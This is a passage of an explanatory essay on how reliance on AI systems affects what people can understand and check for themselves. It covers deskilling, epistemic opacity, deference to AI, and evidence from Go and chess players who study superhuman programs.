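# Does AI improve, degrade or obscure what people can understand and check?

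## What it means to understand a field, and three ways AI can change it

AI's effect on human understanding is the change in what people can explain and check for themselves once they use AI systems in their work. This is separate from its effect on results. A hospital or software firm may do better work after adopting an AI system, while its people come to know their subject better, forget part of what they knew, or receive answers whose basis none of them can understand. These systems range from a program that marks suspicious tissue on a doctor's video screen to large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train on human writing and people use for almost any task that involves text.

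People have long worried that tools weaken the minds of their users. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (English translation in the Perseus Digital Library), the god Theuth offers the king of Egypt writing as an aid to memory. The king replies that people who trust in it will stop practising their memory and gain "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom". AI is a broader tool than earlier ones. A calculator took over arithmetic, whereas one kind of AI system now interprets evidence and reasons in many fields. Crowston and Bolici's *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* therefore treats AI as a general-purpose technology that reopens the old question for more kinds of work. Socrates also complains that a written text only repeats itself when a reader questions it. A language model does reply, so it is a better teacher than a written text, but it can also replace more of the user's own thinking.

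### An answer, knowledge of it, and understanding

A sailor wants to leave a shallow harbour and needs to know when the water will be highest. A friend guesses 3:40 and happens to be right. She now has a correct answer, but she would have believed him just as readily if he had guessed noon. If she instead checks a tide app with a long record of accuracy, she knows that high water is at 3:40, though she may not know why.

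When people move from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why, they come to know its cause, according to a prominent view with roots in Aristotle that Grimm describes in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*. But merely having heard what the cause is seems too little for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard that fits the sailor. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity moves the tides knows the cause, but would still ask how the Moon and the sea are connected.

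Suppose the sailor does keep asking. She learns that the Moon pulls the water on the near side of the Earth harder than it pulls the Earth as a whole, and pulls the water on the far side less hard. The sea therefore bulges on both sides, and her harbour passes through two high waters a day as the Earth turns. The Moon also moves along its orbit, so the harbour takes about fifty extra minutes each day to catch up with it. She can now work out the time of tomorrow's high water from today's.

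Several philosophers think this kind of ability distinguishes understanding from ordinary knowledge. People who grasp how things connect can handle cases nobody has shown them, as car mechanics can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Other philosophers, including Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan, reply that ordinary knowledge also takes abilities and that understanding needs no special ones. The dispute matters less for measuring understanding than it may seem, because both sides expect people who understand to be able to do things that people who have only the answer cannot.

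The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether a person understands. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits Henk de Regt with distinguishing the feeling from understanding itself, since a person can have either without the other. An illusion of understanding is the belief that one understands something better than a test would show. The psychologist Frank Keil found, for example, that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly wrong.

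Understanding is also harder to pass on than knowledge. One traveller can let another know that the train comes at 4:15 just by saying so, but a teacher who explains diabetes clearly can't be sure that the class will understand it as she does. Alison Hills points out that a hearer can accept on someone's word that one thing is true because of another, with only a dim sense of how the two are connected. People can accept an AI system's explanation of its answer in the same way. Some philosophers think that being told an explanation can give the hearer understanding if she already has the right concepts. That seems right for the sailor. If she already thinks in terms of orbits, one paragraph about the Moon may be enough, whereas a beginner may only be able to repeat it.

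### Verifiable understanding

People misjudge how well they understand things, so a useful definition of understanding is one that somebody else can test. A person has verifiable understanding of a field if they can show that, without the AI, they can check a result, rebuild the reasoning behind it and say where it stops holding. These three abilities are adapted from a minimum threshold of human understanding proposed by Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Position*.

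When the app puts today's second high water at nine in the evening, the sailor checks the result and rejects it, because yesterday's came at 3:40 in the afternoon and today's should come at about half past four. She rebuilds the reasoning by working out that time herself from yesterday's tide and the motion of the Moon. She also sees that the result stops holding when a gale blows towards the shore, because the tables allow for the Moon and the Sun but not the weather, and a strong wind can raise the water well above the predicted level.

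A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Anyone can check the time of high water by watching from the quay, even if they could never derive it. Someone else may derive it perfectly but forget about the wind. A test that covers only one ability can therefore overstate how much someone understands.

"Without the AI" means that the examiner removes only the system whose effect is in question, so the sailor may keep her watch, a pencil and last year's almanac. If she explains a result with the system's help, she shows what the two can do together. Lin and colleagues want to know whether she can still reason when that help is absent, late or in dispute. An unaided test measures what people can do after the examiner takes the AI away.

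### Improve, degrade, obscure

AI improves understanding when people come to understand more of their field. It degrades understanding when people lose it or never develop it. It obscures a field when people get results but cannot follow the grounds for them.

AI can obscure a field even when people still understand it as well as they did before. The harbour might buy a system that predicts the water level from years of gauge readings, wind and river flow. Its predictions would be more accurate than any tide table, but nobody could explain how it combines the data. The sailor would understand the tides as well as ever, but she would now act on predictions she could not work out herself. Philosophers would call this epistemic dependence (her belief rests on a source whose reasons she cannot assess) and would call the system epistemically opaque (she cannot know all the steps that matter to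 whether its result is justified). The same system could improve the understanding of an oceanographer who studies its forecasts and discovers that the river matters more than she had thought, and degrade that of a trainee who never opens the tide tables.

Degrading usually begins with cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define the term broadly enough to include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone, and most offloading of that sort does no harm. The danger is lost practice, because people acquire and keep skills by practising them. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, therefore expect that handing a whole task to AI will hinder learning of the skill or let it decay. They do not expect the damage to spread far, because studies of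 cognitive training find that people get better at the task they train on and at little else. This suggests that basic capacities such as working memory and attention are hard to improve or weaken. They leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could change those capacities.

Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, as when the sailor calculates tides for twenty years, then uses the app for ten and can no longer do it herself. Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill because a tool did the work through which people learn it, as with her daughter, who began with the app. According to Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting*, schoolchildren who habitually use AI for their schoolwork are in the daughter's position because they skip the process that would have given them the skill.

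Mother and daughter may get the same mark on an unaided test. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, raises this problem for doctors and uses research on memory to suggest a way to tell the two cases apart. People often relearn material faster than they first learned it, even when they seem to have forgotten it completely, so the mother should recover quickly and the daughter should not. He has not yet tested this prediction on doctors who use AI. He also argues that never-skilling can affect experienced doctors. If they meet an unfamiliar disease and get the diagnosis from the AI before working through the alternatives, they may never learn to recognise the disease.

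Writers on work and technology also use "deskilling" to describe jobs. Crowston and Bolici apply the word wherever the work left for humans demands less skill than the original job. They discuss a study of 5,179 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14 per cent overall and by 34 per cent among novices and low-skilled workers, with little benefit to the most experienced. They read this as deskilling because a worker no longer needs as much skill to perform well. But a job can be deskilled in this sense without any worker losing skill, and some of the novices may have learned from the assistant's suggestions.

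Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. It takes two common forms. The sailor may run aground because no alarm sounded and she did not look at the water. Or she may see a mudbank above the water, decide that the screen must be right, and cast off anyway. Lin and colleagues usefully distinguish this behaviour from the loss of capacity, since a person can lazily defer to the screen and still be able to work out a tide, or distrust every reading while slowly losing the ability to check it. Warnings might reduce automation bias, but people need practice to keep the ability to check.

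### One person, a profession, a society

A profession can understand things that no single member does, and a society can rely on a profession without sharing its understanding. If every sailor in a country stops using the tables while a small office of specialists uses AI to study the coast more closely, the specialists will understand more and the sailors less. The reverse can also happen. A sailor who asks a chatbot about a difficult sandbar learns something, but if she had asked in the sailing club's logbook, the next reader would have learned it too. If all the members ask chatbots instead, each may become better informed while the logbook goes out of date.

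Crowston and Bolici recount a case, published by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues in 2023, in which a whole company lost the ability to carry out one accounting process. Its accountants had relied on a highly automated accounting package until they could no longer do the process without it, and moving to a less automated system then caused disruption. It would have mattered little if one accountant had forgotten the procedure, as long as a colleague remembered it or a file explained it. Lin and colleagues argue that the files are at risk too, because an institution that defers to AI output and stops recording the reasons for its decisions loses the shared context its staff would need to contest that output. They do not measure how often this happens.

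### What an assisted score hides

An invented example shows why the unaided test matters. A team of ten insurance assessors judges a hundred practice claims and gets 70 right. With an AI system, it gets 85 right. After a year of using the system every day, the team judges a hundred new claims of equal difficulty without it and gets 60 right.

A manager who looks only at assisted scores sees a rise from 70 to 85. If she repeats the assisted test at the end of the year, she may well see 85 again, because the system makes up for whatever skill the assessors have lost. She could even mistake the loss for progress if a report gave only the difference between assisted and unassisted scores. That difference grows from 15 points at the start to 25 a year later because the team does worse alone, although the assisted results have not improved. Greengrass warns that AI could hide a similar loss of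 skill in medicine, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown this for AI that advises doctors on diagnosis.

The fall from 70 to 60 is real in this example, but it does not prove that AI caused it. The assessors may have had a bad year, or may have tried less hard at a test without their usual tool. What the manager needs is a comparison group, a similar team that worked through the same year without the system and took the same two tests. She subtracts that team's change from the change in her own:

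effect of AI = (60 − 70) − (change in the comparison team)

| Comparison team, start | Comparison team, a year later | Estimated effect of AI on unaided score |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | −10 |
| 70 | 60 | 0 |
| 70 | 75 | −15 |

In the second row, both teams' scores fell equally, so the AI had no measurable effect on what the assessors could do alone. In the last row, the AI users lost 10 points while the other team gained 5 from a year of ordinary work. The estimated harm is therefore 15 points, because the AI users also missed the gain that practice would have brought. All three estimates assume that the teams were alike at the start, which is more plausible if the AI was assigned at random.

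Even a sound estimate of −10 does not show whether any individual assessor got worse. Suppose five of the ten assessors left during the year, the five who stayed still score 70, and five recruits who trained with the system score 50. The average is 60, although no one has lost a skill. If the comparison team also replaced five people and its recruits reached 70, the problem is never-skilling, which refresher courses for the veterans would not fix.

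## Is it a loss to rely on an AI one cannot check?

After a year with the AI system, the insurance assessors scored 60 on their own, but they may well have still scored 85 with its help. If the system stays available and keeps working, it is unclear what they have lost. People rely every day on doctors and engineers whose work they could not check, and few consider this a loss. Philosophers argued about this kind of reliance long before AI, and much of the current dispute is about whether an AI system is just another expert.

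### Relying on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) writes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer, although he has not gathered the evidence himself. He has good reason to think that the researchers have good reasons for believing it. A patient is in the same position with her doctor. She may not have the evidence for his diagnosis, and may lack the training to collect, judge or even understand it. Hardwig thinks it is still rational for her to believe him.

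A patient could try to work everything out for herself, but she wouldn't have time to do it well, and most of her beliefs would end up crude and untested. She could ask other doctors whether hers is any good, but then she would be relying on them. Hardwig argues that she may refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that her doctor is lying, biased or protecting a colleague. Otherwise she should accept the doctor's view, because "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

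Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent some fifty person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

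He accepts that the patient may believe her doctor, who believes a textbook, whose author believed a colleague, but he requires the chain to end with a person who has the evidence. That condition matters a great deal for AI. In his view, the patient's reasons for trusting her doctor are not evidence about her disease, since the case for the diagnosis was just as strong before she learned that the doctor had good grounds for it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on one another but denies that people who rely on them have no evidence. If the word of a doctor who is nearly always right counts as evidence, the output of a machine that is nearly always right could count too, even if nobody knows the reasons behind it.

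### A process nobody can follow

Each piece of the physicists' evidence was known to someone, so a visitor could in principle have gone from office to office and collected it all. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) thinks that computers have changed this. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter. This includes a trainee, who can often learn the missing steps. Humphreys is more concerned with essential opacity, where human limits make learning them all impossible. Most computer simulations run through so many steps so quickly that no person or group could follow them.

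In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) make the definition more precise by separating access to the steps from the ability to survey them, meaning to check them all in a finite time. The owner of a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, can print out every number in it and every multiplication it performs. She has access to the steps, but could not check billions of them in a lifetime, and she could not learn from the printout what most of the numbers stand for.

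However, opacity alone is not enough to rule out relying on a process. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people have no access to many of their own brain processes, even when they can track the inputs and outputs. A radiologist who spots a tumour at a glance cannot list the steps that led her to it, but hospitals still employ her. Opacity also comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A developer who can find out which part of an X-ray changed the system's answer knows more than a user who sees only the answer, though neither can follow every step.

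### What a track record can justify

Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in believing a result without following the steps that led to it. They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They list four ways to find out whether a simulation is reliable. For example, the makers of a flood simulation could verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its output against measured water levels. They could build several different models and see whether they all predict the same flood. They could look at how often such simulations have succeeded or failed. They could also ask experts, although Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion a weak ground by itself.

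Durán has since extended this approach, which he calls computational reliabilism, from simulations to algorithms more broadly. It is probably somewhat weaker there, because a system that learned from examples often has no equations of the harbour or the human body for its makers to verify it against. They must rely more on comparing its answers with the facts.

The harbour master can use such comparisons to estimate how often her system makes serious errors without knowing how it works. Suppose she picks 300 of its predictions at random, compares them with the gauge and finds no serious error. If the system made serious errors one time in a hundred, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so she can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But her sample covers only the conditions in which she took it. If no hurricane struck in that period, she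 has learned nothing about how accurate the system is during one.

An AI system's good record can also hide a weakness that somebody could exploit. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly patterned patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. When the patch was in the picture, image-recognition systems reported a toaster, almost regardless of what else was there. Nobody would have predicted this from the systems' success on everyday photographs.

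### Who is at the end of the chain?

Durán and Formanek accept that the tests must be reliable and that a researcher who trusts a test should have reasons to trust it. Those reasons may rest on further tests, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. Hardwig's answer for human experts was that the chain ends with a person who has the evidence.

Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this chain. Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance by saying that only trust can be betrayed, so a climber relies on his rope but trusts the friend who holds it. Koskinen accepts the widely held view that scientists must be able to trust one another in this sense, because each depends on work she cannot check. A biologist who does not understand her microscope can still trust the engineers who do. But if an AI system is essentially opaque, even its developers do not fully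 understand how it reaches its results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems but leave out responsibility.

Hardwig's condition, read strictly, fails here. When the harbour system predicts a depth of four metres for tomorrow, no human has the reasons for that figure. The engineers have test results, which are reasons to rely on the system, but Hardwig would not count those as evidence about tomorrow's water. His standard seems too strict, though, because medicine could not meet it either. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. The patient's chain of trust ends with the people who ran the trials, who can answer for the trials without being able to explain how the drug works.

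The same arrangement could work for AI if somebody tests the system properly and takes responsibility for the tests. Koskinen's objection would still have some force, because a system may have learned to weigh a missed tumour against a false alarm in a way that nobody chose. The arrangement would also be harder to maintain if AI systems took their information from other AI systems. Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research expect such chains to form, and warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that critical review by humans could become obsolete.

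### Understanding from an opaque model

A person can be justified in believing something and still understand little about it. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argues that grasping how the parts of a subject fit together has a value of its own. Catherine Elgin adds that some of the ideas involved can be false. For example, physics students learn how gases behave by pretending that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. On Elgin's view, a simple, slightly wrong model could teach them more than a perfectly accurate one they cannot follow.

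Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, replies that scientists can gain understanding from a model whose workings they do not know, provided that independent evidence connects it to its subject. She worries about the lack of such evidence, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than about opacity. Two of her examples are opaque systems, one that classifies photographs of skin lesions and one that supposedly infers people's sexual orientation from their faces. Doctors already know a good deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence about faces and orientation, and that system may only be detecting make-up or the angle of the camera.

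AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is a good test of her argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold learned from shapes found in laboratories to predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. In a 2020 contest, entrants predicted the shapes of proteins whose structures were not yet public, and AlphaFold's predictions for most of them came close to the laboratory results. This is strong independent evidence of the kind Sullivan asks for.

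A biologist who looks at a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold may see that a mutation sits in the pocket where a drug normally binds, and so understand why the drug fails in some patients. She still could not explain why the protein folds into that shape. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object to Sullivan that a poorly understood network can give scientists only a weak kind of understanding that does not explain why things happen. Their objection seems right about folding, the problem AlphaFold solves, but too pessimistic about the drug, because the biologist can explain its failure once she has the shape.

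She can do this only if she knows when to believe the prediction. AlphaFold helps by attaching a confidence score to each part of a shape. Many scientists have less guidance. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes learned systems as measuring instruments whose users often cannot directly access the training data and know little about where the instrument fails. In medical imaging, for example, computer scientists often develop and validate a system that clinicians later adopt. Evidence linking the model to what it measures may exist, but the clinician who reads the output may not have seen it or know which patients it covered.

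### Abilities that move into tools

Some philosophers would object to judging people by an unaided test. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes in a notebook what other people would remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, just as a woman with a good memory believed it before she recalled it. If so, testing Otto without his notebook tests only part of his mind.

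The history of tools gives this view some support. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, note that when people handed memory and calculation to writing and machines, this often reorganised their mental work rather than weakening it. Engineers did not come to know less about bridges when they gave up logarithm tables. They still understood what the calculation was for and could recognise an implausible result, such as a weight far too low for a bridge.

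Gutoreva and colleagues think generative AI is different because it also explains, weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. Otto wrote his notebook himself and accepted each entry as he wrote it. If the notebook generated entries itself, he would need some way to notice wrong ones. Koskinen reports that philosophers of the extended mind disagree about whether a person must be able to monitor an instrument to form a single knower with it. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard hold that this is necessary, while Clark thinks the requirement is too demanding.

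Otto's case shows that a person can lose an unaided ability without losing knowledge. Testing her without the tool is still useful, because she may have to judge whether the tool is working, and she cannot use the tool's own answer to do that.

### When to overrule the system

A doctor who can still judge for herself must decide what to do when the AI disagrees with her. Suppose each says only whether a scan shows a tumour, the doctor is right on 70 per cent of scans, the AI is right on 90 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree on 34 scans in a hundred. The AI will be right on 27 of those and the doctor on 7, so if she always follows her own judgement, she will get 20 fewer scans right than if she always followed the AI.

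*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes a view it calls AI preemptionism, which holds that when a system has proven more reliable than its user, its answer should replace the user's own reasons rather than be added to them. Lange rejects this view. The system may have missed something that a doctor using it knows, and its success encourages her to assume that it hasn't. A human colleague might hesitate or make a visible slip in reasoning, but many AI systems give no such warning. If the doctor drops her own reasons and the system supplies none, she has nothing to support the verdict.

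Lange would have her defer to the system by default, except in four situations. The first is when the case falls outside the range for which the system was validated, such as a child when it was validated only on adults. The second is when the system has shown bias or repeated errors, and the third is when a comparably reliable human or AI reaches a different conclusion. The fourth is when she knows something the system probably did not take into account, such as an operation last month that left a scar. In the numerical example, she improves on the system only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. She might well be right that often when she relies on knowledge like that of the scar, but she is right in only about one in five of all their disagreements, so overruling the system every time would not improve on it.

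When none of the four exceptions applies, Lange's doctor defers just as a preemptionist would. Lange hopes that looking out for exceptions will keep experts in practice, but offers no evidence that it does. It may give the doctor much less practice than making a diagnosis, and she needs diagnostic skill to recognise an exception. A hospital could keep her in practice more directly by having her record her own reading before she sees the system's. Lange also concedes that few current AI systems would qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

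### Does reliance wear away its own justification?

The worry about lost practice leads to a stronger objection, that reliance on AI undermines itself. The argument has four steps:

1. People are justified in trusting a source only if someone is able to check it.
2. Checking it takes understanding of the field.
3. Relying on the source removes the practice that keeps this understanding alive.
4. So the longer people rely on the source, the weaker their justification for trusting it becomes.

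Hardwig supports the claim that someone must be able to check the source, at least for human experts. A strict reliabilist would deny it, since on that view a process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. But people deciding whether to use a system need some way to tell whether it is reliable. Somebody also has to repeat the check, because developers update their systems and hospitals see new kinds of patients.

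People can check some AI output without understanding the field. Anyone who can read a gauge can check the harbour system, and a small trusted program can check every step of a formal proof that no mathematician has followed, though a person still has to confirm that the theorem as stated is the one intended. In other fields, checking depends on expert judgement. Developers often test a medical-imaging system by comparing its output with labels that clinicians supplied. If clinicians lose the ability to read scans, the labels get worse, and so does every test that depends on them. Checking legal advice or a historical interpretation also takes expertise, because a fluent answer can convince a reader without being correct.

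Whether reliance on AI removes the needed practice is an empirical question. Evidence from colonoscopy suggests that specialists can get worse at finding growths unaided after working with AI, but people can also use AI to study their field more closely. Even if most users lose skill, the argument holds only if the people who check the system lose it too. A profession could prevent that by having some members keep practicing without AI.

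Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, gives another reason to expect people's understanding to erode. Hila distinguishes reflective justification, where a person grasps the reasons for a belief, from justification that comes from a reliable source. Hila argues that language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified reflectively. Because the answers are usually right, users have less incentive to understand them, and over time fewer people produce knowledge they understand. To counter this, Hila proposes norms for users and institutions, and possibly laws.

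The best reply, from Hardwig's side, is that most people never had reflective justification for most of what they believe, so someone who asks a chatbot about lung cancer instead of consulting an encyclopedia may lose very little. Hila's own standard allows for this, because it lets people who don't know the reasons for a claim assess the reliability of its source instead. The loss is more serious when a lawyer stops reading the cases her advice depends on, because others rely on experts to have looked at the evidence. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* likewise defends thinking for oneself as an ideal for experts.

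Reviewers who rely on an AI system could get worse at catching its errors without their manager noticing. In an invented example, the system makes 5 errors in every 100 insurance claims. Experienced reviewers at first catch 3 and miss 2, but after some years of relying on the system they catch only 1 and miss 4. Although the system has not changed, the manager sees reported errors fall from 3 to 1 and may conclude that it has improved. If it had improved, to 2 errors in 100, even the weakened reviewers would miss fewer errors than before, but she could not tell from the reports which had happened. To find out, she would have to slip claims with known errors into the pile and count how many the reviewers catch.

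## Go and chess: learning from programs that play better than people

Tournament games show what Go and chess players can do without AI, because players are not allowed to consult a program during a game. In most other fields, somebody has to design a special test to find this out. Programs far stronger than the best humans can score every move in these games. Game records go back to long before such programs existed, so researchers can compare play before and after the programs arrived.

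### What changed after AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player has about 250 possible moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one that proposed moves and one that predicted the winner. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

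AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became famous. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators said no human would play it. The engineers found that the estimated chance of a human playing it was 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply and went on to lose. The move was epistemically opaque, since nobody could follow all the calculation behind it, but players could still study its effect on the board.

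Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. He concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself, beat that version by 89 games to 11.

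Professionals soon had programs of this strength on their own computers. To find out whether their play improved, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each position they had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose a move of its own. KataGo then estimated the chance of winning after its own move and after the player's:

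decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives 55 per cent for its own move and 52 per cent for the player's, the player's move scores 97.

The average quality of play hardly rose for 66 years, then climbed steeply after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues adjusted for who was playing, so strong newcomers replacing weaker players cannot fully explain the climb.

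They also measured how early each game became new, meaning the first move at which its whole sequence matched no earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that became new at move 8 scores 52 and one that became new at move 20 scores 40. This score tends to fall over the years, because a growing database leaves fewer sequences untried, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo.

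New moves also became better. Before AlphaGo, the move that first made a game differ from earlier games scored on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

It is hard to say whether 0.60 percentage points per move is a lot. The blogger TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the data suggest a minimal effect on human performance. But each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so saving 0.60 points on each would raise a player's chance of winning by roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who still played at the old standard. That figure relies on KataGo's estimates, though, and a human can easily lose an advantage that a program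 would keep.

Professionals make most of their large errors later in the game. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied 200 professional games from after 2016 and counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points of territory compared with KataGo's choice. They followed each game until either side's chance of winning fell below 10 per cent. The players made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate was about 5 to 10 per cent between moves 80 and 150 and approached 15 per cent near move 180. The improvement that Shin and colleagues found may therefore decide few games. Cerioli and colleagues did not measure errors before 2016, so their figures do not show whether AI has also helped players in the later stages.

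### Better understanding or a better memory?

Players could have raised their scores by memorising what the programs play, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. When they left out the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 about 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players' replies just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice improved too, although a memorised sequence would have run out by then.

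To test whether players had merely copied new sequences from programs, the researchers had a program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the records as if they dated from just before AlphaGo. Many copied sequences should then no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, but they could miss a good deal of memorising. Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, and use them in many games. The whole-board position at move 25 can be new even when both players know the patterns in three of the corners by heart. A player may also have memorised two or three good moves for the same pattern and chosen one that KataGo did not rank first.

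A player who has only memorized a corner sequence scores as well on decision quality as one who knows why it works, as long as both play it where it fits. To tell them apart, researchers could show professionals positions where stones elsewhere on the board make the usual sequence a mistake, and ask what they would play and why. This would test whether they can say where a result stops holding, which is part of verifiable understanding.

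A comparison of play before and after 2016 also does not show whether AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This suggests that the programs caused the improvement, although military service may have disrupted the soldiers' training in other ways.

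### Do players now play alike?

Programs that show everyone the same best move could make everyone play the same way. Shin Jin-seo, a leading South Korean professional, has said that all players now study with AI and that he tried to move his aggressive style closer to the AI's. He also warned players against giving up their own style to imitate the programs, according to Asia Today's *알파고 10년, 바둑과 AI시대를 바꾼 시간*, a report from an event marking ten years since the AlphaGo match. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that agreement between human moves and those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017.

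The longer history makes the change look smaller. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing mainly on the first two moves. The variety of openings reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, then settled again. Players in the 1930s had tried far more new ideas. Beheim points out that programs trained without human games came to favour many of the openings that people had developed over centuries. This suggests that Ke Jie's verdict on human Go was too harsh, at least for the opening.

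Two moves per player pair are too few to show much about later play, however. Beheim followed games to the seventh move and found that one major family of openings had become much more varied before AlphaGo and less varied afterwards. Cerioli and colleagues cite Choi and others, who found players converging on fewer patterns.

Players could be using fewer patterns even though Shin and colleagues found more novelty. Suppose professionals replace their twelve corner patterns with four new ones. Four patterns can fill four corners in 4⁴, or 256, ways, and at first nearly all of those boards would be new. The novelty score would rise even though players were using a third as many patterns.

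Cerioli and colleagues found another way in which professionals have come to play more like the programs. They measured what they call tension, which is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several fights at once. Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its old level. Stronger human players tend to have less tension in their games, so a general gain in skill would not explain the rise. The researchers think that players have learned from programs to leave more fights open. The rise started eight years before AlphaGo's victory, and they link its beginning to weaker programs such as Crazy Stone. Their main evidence for that link is the timing.

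### Finding a new idea inside AlphaZero

A player who copies a good move learns one example, but she has to work out the idea behind it to use it in other positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas inside the chess program AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess on its own, without any human games.

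When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers, called its internal activity. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this activity, meaning a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) provided some support for this assumption in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, where they accurately predicted many familiar human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity.

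To find an unfamiliar concept, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it had considered. They looked for a set of weights that, applied to the network's internal activity, gives the chosen line a higher score. If the activity were only three numbers, (4, 1, 3) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 5) on the worse one, the weights (1, 0, 0) would work because they give scores of 4 and 1. A real layer can have more than 16,000 numbers, and the weights have to favour the chosen line at each step for many moves ahead. The method also compares the chosen line with worse lines that branch off later, which makes the weights less likely to fit by accident. It keeps most of the weights at or near zero so that the result captures one idea rather than a mixture. If the purpose of a plan is to prevent something, the method looks for weights that score the chosen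 line lower.

To find positions likely to contain advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues selected those where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This produced many candidate concepts, including some that people already knew and some that applied to only one position.

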